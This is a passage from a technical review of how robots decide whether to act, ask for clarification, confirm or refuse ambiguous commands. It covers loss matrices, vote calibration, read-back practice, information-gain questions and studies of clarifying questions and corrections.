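| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | Never ask |

None of the six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, regardless of the stated penalty for asking. Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. All six models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

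Asking a question helped a lot when the person's reply used the same words as the robot's list of possible causes. The four models with enough data to measure this diagnosed the cause correctly 70% to 81% of the time when they asked, but without asking they did no better than always naming the most common cause. When the researchers rephrased the replies as a person might say them, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

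That drop could make acting alone better than asking. Qwen2.5-VL diagnosed about 32% of failed grasps correctly without help, so the penalty for acting alone would be about 7.8 units. If its accuracy after asking were 54% for these failures, the penalty for asking would be about 8.6 units. *CLEAT* (2026) also argues that the value of a software agent's question depends on how well the agent uses the answer.

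The robot may also have a source of information that is easier to consult than a person. A simple classifier using the robot's force sensors identified the cause of failed grasps 99% of the time, but no image classifier did better than about 55%. When the penalty was 6 or more for asking a question and 0.5 for reading the sensors, reading the sensors was the best choice for four of the six models.

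Pathak and Krishna studied failed tasks, but their calculation also applies to ambiguous commands if p is the probability that the robot has interpreted the command correctly. Asking a question can't remove the risk that the answer is wrong. If a surgeon names the wrong vial 5% of the time and each mistake causes a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss after asking is still 50 units. To reduce that loss, the robot would need another safeguard, such as checking the label against the planned procedure.

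### Four conditions, three actions

So far, the robot has had to choose only between acting and asking. CATWAY, the system that Derner introduced in November 2026, can also refuse. It estimates the probabilities that a command is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then uses this loss matrix to choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
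|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe command costs 2 because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out.

To find the expected cost of an action, CATWAY multiplies each entry in its row by the probability of that condition and adds the results. Comparing the three rows gives these rules:

- Execute if p(clear) > 5p(ambiguous) + 2p(infeasible) + 18p(unsafe).
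- Refuse if 4p(infeasible) + 5p(unsafe) > 3.
- Otherwise, ask.

If a command can only be clear or ambiguous, the basic rule applies with L = 5 and q = 1, so the threshold for acting is again 5/6. If it can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 0.95. The robot refuses when the probability that the command is unsafe is above 0.6, and otherwise asks.

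A small change in the estimated risk can change whether a robot acts or asks. Suppose a factory robot estimates that a command has a 90% chance of being clear, 6% of being ambiguous, 1% of being infeasible and 3% of being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.93 for executing the command and 0.97 for asking, so the robot executes it. If the chance that the command is clear falls to 89% and the chance that it is unsafe rises to 4%, the expected loss is 1.13 for executing and 0.98 for asking, so the robot asks.

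After the person replies, CATWAY estimates the probabilities again and either executes the command or refuses it. The robot can therefore carry out a command that it had just rated too risky, even though it has learned nothing new. Suppose a command has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The penalty is 2.0 for executing, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the person just says "Yes, go ahead" and the probabilities stay the same, the robot can't ask again, so it executes the command because that has a lower penalty than refusing. Someone operating dangerous machinery should probably lower the penalty for refusing in the second round, or have the robot consult someone else.

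### Why ten identical votes can mislead

The loss matrix is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. One way to estimate them is to have a language model classify the command ten times and count the votes. If n of the ten votes name a condition, Derner estimates its probability as

(n + ν) / (10 + 4ν),

where ν is a small number that leaves some probability for the conditions that got no votes. Derner chooses the value of ν that best fits a set of labeled commands.

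Ten identical votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from the same model reading the same description. If the model misses one type of bolt the first time, it may well miss it the other nine times. The votes were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the labeled commands, depending on the model. In a later test on household commands, Gemma 4 without a reasoning step unanimously classified 199 commands as clear, and 38 of those classifications (19%) were wrong according to the labels.

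Raising ν makes the robot more cautious, but it affects every unanimous vote at once. With Derner's loss matrix, a robot that relies only on votes executes all commands with ten "clear" votes if ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417) and asks about all of them otherwise. The fitted value for Gemma 4 was 0.447, so the robot asked every time. In new settings, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" verdicts were right, so none of those questions was needed. A value of 0.398 would have made the robot execute all 42 commands.

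CATWAY avoids this by also having the model rate from 0 to 1 how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the command is. A logistic regression combines the ratings with the votes, so two commands with ten "clear" votes each can get different probabilities, and the robot can execute one and ask about the other.

### How well CATWAY works

Derner tested CATWAY with three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a reasoning step. He fitted the system on 432 household commands, some of them from *AmbiK*, and left it unchanged for three tests:

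- 441 other household commands.
- 181 commands in two new domains, an assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot. Derner wrote each task in a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe version.
- 198 smart-home navigation commands from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by other researchers that has no unsafe commands.

The models received written descriptions of the scenes, and no robot carried out the plans. The table shows the average loss per command across the six model setups. With the direct prompt, the model chooses to execute, ask or refuse. The cost-aware prompt also gives it the loss matrix. The conformal rule adapts KnowNo's method to votes over the four conditions.

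| Method | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household commands, CATWAY had a significantly lower loss than both prompts in all six setups. It was significantly better than the cost-aware prompt in only two of six setups in the new domains and two of six on TRUST-NAV, and it did not differ significantly from the conformal rule on either set. Losses in the new domains were low for every method, partly because the commands were easier for the models to classify.

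CATWAY also needs eleven model responses per decision, compared with one for each prompt. A version that needs only two had average losses of 0.325, 0.073 and 0.126, so most of the benefit doesn't require ten votes.

The tests included 142 unsafe commands, and CATWAY executed none of them in any setup, even after a scripted person insisted. The true failure rate for each setup could still be as high as 2.1%, at 95% confidence. The result also doesn't show that CATWAY is safer than simpler methods, because over 852 first decisions about unsafe commands, the direct prompt executed only one and the cost-aware prompt only four. Most of CATWAY's advantage therefore comes from avoiding less serious mistakes.

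Because CATWAY is more cautious, it executed 72% of the clear household commands, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. A person giving 100 clear commands would therefore have about 28 questioned or refused instead of 8. The extra questions and refusals are worthwhile under the loss matrix, but the person might disagree.

### Can a model just follow the costs?

The cost-aware prompt did fairly well, so a robot may not need a separate system to apply the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied this with eight language models that had to either act on their own predictions or pass the decision to a person. The tasks involved hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, not robots.

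When no penalties were stated, the models had very different thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right was above about 53%, but GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. An overconfident model acts too readily even if its threshold is right. If it overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points, a threshold of 83% lets it act when its true accuracy is only 73%.

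The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking for help, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for answering rather than asking. With this information alone, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62%, and when it could also reason at length, this rose to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% when told the penalties, and to 87% when it also reasoned more.

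Training worked better. Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes after training on examples that included calculations of the expected costs, even on a type of task that was not in its training. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction, and without that figure the model's score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, but a robot rarely has the exact probability that it has understood a command.

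### A score that rewards silence

Researchers also need a way to compare robots that ask different numbers of questions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a score called Clarification Utility for robots that help people over several days:

score = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Asking more questions lowers the score unless accuracy rises enough to compensate. This discourages needless questions, but the penalty is very large. A robot that never asks questions and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. A robot that asks at every second step and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90/1.5, or 0.60, and would score only 0.67 even if it were right every time.

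Under this formula, asking one more question raises the score only if it increases expected accuracy on that step by more than the current score. If a robot's score is 0.70, an error-free answer raises it only if the robot has less than a 30% chance of being right without asking. If this robot must choose between two equally likely vials, it has a 50% chance of being right, so it scores higher by guessing.

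The penalty for asking a question also rises as the robot improves. At a score of 0.90, asking is worthwhile only if the robot has less than a 10% chance of being right without asking.

A score based on penalties can give the opposite ranking. Over 100 steps, the silent robot makes 30 errors, while the other makes 10 errors and asks 50 questions. If the penalty is 5 for each error and 1 for each question, the totals are 150 and 100, so the robot that asks is better. It wins whenever the penalty for an error is more than 2.5 times the penalty for a question. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes all questions equally, but the larger problem is that it also penalizes all errors equally.

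The accuracy and number of questions reported alongside the score are more useful than the score itself, because readers can decide for themselves how much each error and each question matters. An evaluation of a robot that handles dangerous objects also needs to count dangerous errors separately.

### Who sets the costs?

Derner describes the numbers in the loss matrix as a preference, not an estimate of real losses, and lets the operator choose them. LookOut's users could change its default values or set the thresholds directly. This flexibility is useful because, as *UtilityBench* (2026) notes, people differ in how they perceive risks and in how they feel about the risks they perceive.

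The person annoyed by a robot's questions may not be the one hurt by its mistakes. A surgeon who lowers the robot's penalty for errors to stop the interruptions risks the patient's life. It seems reasonable to let users choose how often a robot asks about low-risk choices, such as which cup to bring, while the hospital or manufacturer sets minimum penalties for errors in dangerous actions and prevents users from lowering them.

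The losses also have to depend on the task. A nurse's robot might carry both cups and vials, and one value of L can't suit both. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a command about a vial is clear, but uses the cup's value of 5. It acts, with an expected loss of 100 units, when asking would have had an expected loss of 0.9. If it instead uses the vial's value for a cup and is 95% sure the command is clear, it asks, with an expected loss of 0.95, when acting would have had an expected loss of 0.25.

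In a single case, underestimating how serious an error would be does much more harm than overestimating it, but the harm from overestimating adds up over thousands of commands. People who get too many questions may also turn the checks off.

Small errors in estimating a large penalty matter less. If the true penalty for a wrong vial is 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises only from 0.9990 to 0.9995, and a robot that already asks about every vial can keep doing so. The operator mainly has to get the order of magnitude right and recognize which objects are dangerous.

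Derner recalculated CATWAY's decisions with penalties from 5 to 100 for executing an unsafe command. Its average loss in the new domains stayed between 0.050 and 0.091, which shows that the system can adapt to different penalties without refitting. But he scored the decisions using the same penalties that produced them, so the test doesn't show how much damage a robot would do if its operator had set the penalties wrong.

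## How a robot should confirm what was meant

Once a robot decides to check a command with the person who gave it, it must choose what to say. Suppose a surgeon says "pass me the vial" and the tray holds lidocaine, a local anesthetic, on the left and saline on the right. The robot could ask a clarification question, such as "The left vial or the right one?" It could pick a reading and ask for confirmation, as in "Shall I pass the lidocaine?" Or it could announce "Passing the lidocaine" as it starts to move, and rely on the surgeon to object if it is wrong.

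### Which errors each one catches

A robot asks a clarification question only when it has detected an ambiguity. If its camera missed the saline vial, it reaches for the lidocaine without asking. Routine confirmation doesn't depend on detecting the ambiguity. A robot that confirms before every handover would ask "Shall I pass the lidocaine?", and the surgeon could answer "No, the saline", even if the robot hadn't detected the saline.

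A confirmation works only if it names the reading the robot has chosen. If the robot has chosen the lidocaine over the saline, "Shall I pass the vial?" fits both vials, so a surgeon who wants the saline will say yes. A useful confirmation would sound wrong to someone who meant something else. A robot that has missed an ambiguity can't identify which detail would sound wrong, so it should add details that the command left out, as in "the lidocaine, from the left of the tray". "Adjust the pillow" leaves out the specific action, so the robot should say that it is going to straighten the pillow.

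If the robot has misread a label, it will ask the surgeon to confirm "lidocaine" while reaching for the saline, and the surgeon will have no reason to object. Holding up the vial with its label toward the surgeon would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

| What went wrong | Clarification question | Confirmation that names the reading | Announcement while starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sees two vials and can't tell which one the surgeon wants | Catches it | Catches a wrong guess | Catches a wrong guess if the surgeon objects in time |
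| The robot overlooked one vial | Misses it | Catches a wrong choice | Catches a wrong choice if the surgeon objects in time |
| The robot misread a label | Misses it | Misses it unless the surgeon can see the vial | Misses it unless the surgeon can see the vial |
| The surgeon named the wrong drug | Misses it | May make the surgeon notice | May make the surgeon notice |

Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe a robot that announces its assumption and then acts without waiting for a reply. Someone tells it to "get the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that it must not move. Only one reading is allowed, so the robot says it assumes the person wants the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the other, and sets off. Jackson and Williams considered making it wait for a yes, but decided that this would slow down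 people who probably wanted the plastic vase anyway. They suggest waiting when a wrong assumption could have serious consequences.

That seems like the right dividing line, because an announcement gives the person only until the first irreversible movement to object. That is plenty of time when a robot is crossing a room to fetch a vase, but very little when its scissors are already next to a duct.

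### Read-back in aviation and medicine

Air traffic control has relied on spoken confirmation for decades. A controller gives an instruction, such as an altitude, and the pilot repeats it while the controller listens for mistakes. Hospitals use the same procedure, called read-back, for spoken drug orders and for test results given over the phone.

Measured error rates are low but not negligible. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) reports communication errors in fewer than 1% of messages. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), hospital laboratories asked whoever took a phoned result to repeat it, which revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). That count excludes any errors the read-back missed.

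Read-back fails if the first speaker doesn't listen to it properly. Air traffic controllers sometimes miss a wrong read-back, which aviation researchers call a hearback error. Read-back also can't correct an order that was wrong from the start, since a nurse can accurately repeat a dose that the doctor got wrong.

A read-back can itself be ambiguous. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew began takeoff without clearance. The first officer had read back the route instructions and added that they were "now at takeoff", which the controller took to mean that the plane was waiting in position. The KLM plane hit another plane on the runway, and 583 people died. Fog and a blocked radio message also contributed.

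Pilots confirm an instruction by reading back the controller's words. This works because aviation has standardized most of those words, and a runway number refers to only one runway. People at home don't talk that way, so repeating "pass me the vial" would not help a robot confirm which vial was meant. The robot has to read back its interpretation instead.

### Choosing the question

When several readings remain, some questions are better than others. Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, proposed asking the question that the robot expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is log₂ n bits when there are n equally likely readings. Four equally likely vials therefore give 2 bits. The expected information from a question is

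information = entropy now − average entropy after the answer,

where the average weights each answer by its probability.

Suppose two of the four vials are on the left and two are on the right. Asking "Is it on the left?" leaves two possible vials whatever the answer, so the question removes 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty.

Suppose one of four equally likely vials has a red cap. The question "Is it the red one?" has a one-in-four chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a three-in-four chance of a no, which leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty left is 1.19 bits, so the question removes only 0.81 of the original 2 bits. If the robot halves the set of possible vials with each question, it always finds the right one in two questions. Asking about one vial at a time takes 2.25 questions on average, and sometimes three.

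A yes-or-no question can't always split the probability evenly. If the lidocaine has a probability of 0.7 and the other three vials have 0.1 each, asking about the lidocaine yields 0.88 bits on average, while asking about a pair that includes it yields 0.72. The best yes-or-no question is then "Shall I pass the lidocaine?", which is also a confirmation.

An open question such as "Which one?" could yield the full 2 bits at once, but only if the robot can match the person's description to a single vial.

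The robot should count interchangeable readings as one before it calculates how much information a question would yield. If each side of the tray holds one vial of lidocaine and one of saline, and the robot counts all four vials separately, "Left or right?" and "Lidocaine or saline?" both yield 1 bit, even though the surgeon only cares which drug the robot picks.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* applies a similar method to cooking. The robot estimates how each possible answer would change its beliefs about the meal. "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question if the robot is deciding between oatmeal and a parfait.

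For simplicity, the researchers treat every answer as equally likely. With the four vials, this assumption would give "Is it the red one?" a value of 1.21 bits, and the robot would wrongly choose it over a question that splits the vials in half. In 967 simulated sessions, the questions still raised the share of steps at which the robot's best guess about the meal was right from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. The robot averaged about 1.9 questions per session. But the simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the researchers ran only three trials with real people.

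### A robot arm that asks first

Most VLAs cannot ask questions. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) adds this ability by connecting a small vision-language model, which handles the conversation, to a separate model that moves the arm.

The vision-language model examines the scene and the command, then outputs a signal. If the signal is "ambiguous", the arm stays still while the system asks a question. The system adds the answer to the conversation and checks again. When only one reading remains, it rewrites "Put the fruit on the plate" as, for example, "Put the apple on the plate". It then checks whether there is an apple, and either starts the arm or refuses.

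The researchers first taught the vision-language model to ask questions, using 1,150 synthetic dialogues. When they let later movement training change this model, it completely lost the ability to resolve ambiguity, and the robot failed at the task. They solved the problem by freezing the vision-language model and training only the motor model and the connection between the two. The robot then succeeded in 93% of trials on the fruit tasks.

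Across 11 tasks with a real arm, the system succeeded in 82.7% of 220 trials. The VLA π0 succeeded in 79.1% when it received the clear instruction directly, and π0 combined with a conversational model 36 times larger succeeded in 78.2%. These gaps amount to 8 and 10 trials, so they could easily be due to chance. Giving the new system the clear instruction from the start made almost no difference, so its conversations were rarely the reason it failed.

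Every task began with an ambiguous command of a type the system had trained on, so the test can't show whether the system asks questions too often.

The system produces the sentence a good confirmation needs, "Put the apple on the plate", but sends it straight to the motor model. Saying it aloud before the arm moves would be an easy way to catch a misunderstood answer.

### Commands that arrive during a task

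People also give commands to robots that are already busy. In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) describe a household system that checks each new command before changing its plan. A language model checks whether the action matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the location is clear. If either is unclear, the system asks a question and offers a short list of options that fit the robot's skills and the home.

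These checks don't cover every kind of ambiguity. The instruction "Pass me the vial from the tray" could satisfy both, because the action and the location are clear even if the tray holds two different vials.

After resolving any ambiguity, the system decides whether to do the new job immediately, queue it, or combine it with a trip the robot is already going to make. Each skill has a label that specifies whether the robot can interrupt it at any time, only at a safe point, or not at all. These labels also matter for clarification, because an answer may arrive while the robot is holding something it would drop if it stopped.

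Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 120 written episodes. In each one, it had to choose whether to interrupt the current task, queue the new one, combine the two, or ask a question. It chose correctly in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 59.2% when the same language model chose directly. Only 21 episodes called for a question, so the 74.2% figure does not measure how often the system detects ambiguity.

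Of the 31 errors, 28 began when the language model translated the command into a structured form. Most of the errors led the robot to ask a question instead of taking a wrong action, which is a good way to fail as long as it doesn't happen too often. With a larger language model, the system chose correctly 91.6% of the time and the direct method 87.5%, so the system lost much of its advantage.

The system made the right choice in 95.6% of trials on a real humanoid robot. Those trials tested interrupting, queuing and combining tasks, but none was designed to require the robot to ask a question.

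### Interruptions and automatic approval

A robot's questions can prevent errors, but they can also cause them by interrupting people. In *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses giving drugs to patients. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. Busy periods may cause both interruptions and errors, so interruptions may not explain the whole increase. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about hospital robots that ask a lot of questions.

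The cooking robot is designed to space out its questions. The penalty for interrupting is highest just after it has asked something, then falls steadily to a minimum. This prevents a burst of questions, but it could also suppress an urgent one.

If a robot asks people to confirm every command, they stop paying attention. The detector in the earlier calculation passes about 768 of 1,000 commands, including 7 or 8 ambiguous ones. If the robot guesses right half the time, it misinterprets about four of the commands that pass. Someone who has to confirm all 768 will say "yes" about 200 times for every time they should say "no".

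Studies of computer alerts suggest that people can get into the habit of ignoring them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit can carry over to important ones. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared.

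Neither study involved robots, and a spoken sentence may hold attention better than a familiar box on a screen. But it seems sensible to save explicit confirmation for dangerous actions and use announcements for the rest. For the most dangerous actions, the robot could ask a question such as "Which drug do you want?", which nobody can answer with an automatic yes.

### Questions about vague requests

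People may welcome questions when their request is very vague. *CLARA* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2023 system of the same name, tested this with requests such as "tidy the desk up". A chatbot asks where things should go, then shows the person a generated picture of the finished desk. The person can approve the picture or ask for changes.

Six people tried the system and two alternatives and rated each from 1 to 5. One alternative was Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture without asking any questions. In the other, Gemini drew the picture from the chatbot's final description.

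| Average rating | Gemini alone | Chatbot's questions, Gemini's picture | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture matches what I wanted | 1.40 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| I am satisfied with the interaction | 1.30 | 3.17 | 3.37 |

The questions seem to account for most of the improvement, since the ratings were similar whichever program drew the picture. But six people is a very small sample, no robot moved anything, and even the best score for matching the person's intention was just below the middle of the scale.

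An advantage of a picture over a spoken confirmation is that it also covers objects nobody thought to mention. If the robot plans to throw away a receipt, the person may notice that it is missing from the picture. However, image generators make mistakes. Gemini sometimes added objects nobody had requested, so a person might reject a good plan because of a bad picture or approve a picture the robot can't reproduce.

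### When a question implies consent

Asking "Which one?" suggests that the robot is willing to carry out at least one version of the command. This is harmless when someone wants a cup, but not when the command is to hurt someone or break something.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested how a robot's clarifying question affects moral judgments in 58 people. In one video, a person tells a robot to "knock over the computer" in a laboratory with two computers, and the robot asks whether to knock over the left one or the right one. In the control video, the person asks it to inspect the computer, and the robot asks a similar question. Before and after watching, viewers rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was.

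Both ratings increased more among people who saw the first video, by about one standard deviation. The robot's question apparently made it seem willing to cause damage, and the viewers also came to see the damage as more acceptable.

The researchers note that the person's request might have caused the change, since only one group heard anyone ask for damage. Their 2022 experiment, which helps with this problem, had eighty people watch someone ask a robot to steal "the cash box" when there were two. Half saw the robot ask which box to steal, and the rest saw it explain that it couldn't steal either because stealing is forbidden.

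Everyone heard the same request, but the people who heard the robot's question rated the theft as more permissible. The data were about 19 times as likely if the robot's reply had this effect as if it had none (Bayes factor 18.7). The evidence for a difference in how willing the robot seemed was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of almost 13,000.

The request alone therefore can't explain the difference. The refusal may have strengthened people's objection to stealing, without the question weakening it. The video also stopped before the robot would have refused to steal whichever box the person chose, and seeing that refusal might have reduced the effect. Both experiments measured opinions right after a short video, so they don't show whether anyone would behave differently.

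The remedy is to check whether each reading is allowed before asking about any of them. If none is allowed, Jackson and Williams' robot refuses and explains why. If several are, it asks only about those. A robot told to "pour the bleach into the bottle" should therefore not ask which bottle if one holds milk and the other water.

Their robot also drops readings it can't carry out, which is riskier. The person may want the cup that the robot can't reach, so the robot should at least mention the cup it has ruled out, as it does with the fragile vase.

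### When the person is mistaken

People can be wrong when they answer a question or correct a robot. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot should do when someone corrects it about where an object is. The robot can accept the correction, reject it, look for itself, or ask the person about it.

Let π be the probability that the correction is true. If accepting a false correction costs A and rejecting a true one costs R, the expected costs are:

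- Accept: (1 − π)A
- Reject: πR
- Look: the cost of looking, if this is certain to settle the matter
- Ask: the cost of the question, plus the expected cost of an unhelpful or wrong answer

In the paper's example, the robot needs a saltshaker, and the person says it is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5. With A and R both set to 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction.

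The researchers tested this method in a text simulation of household tasks. Using knowledge of where objects usually are, the robot wrongly accepted or rejected 4 corrections in 308 scenarios. A robot that had the same knowledge but could only accept or reject corrections made 32 errors. However, the full method was not clearly more efficient overall than one that could ask questions but not look. No people took part, and a single look almost always resolved the uncertainty, which it often would not do in a cluttered kitchen.

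The same calculation gives a robot in an operating room a strong reason to read the label before it accepts what someone says about a vial.

A robot can't learn what a surgeon wants by looking. If the surgeon says "No, the other vial", the robot can check what the other vial contains, but not whether the surgeon has changed the plan or misspoken. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the surgeon no information that would help them notice a slip. It would be better to say, "The other vial is saline, and the next step calls for lidocaine. Do you still want the saline?"
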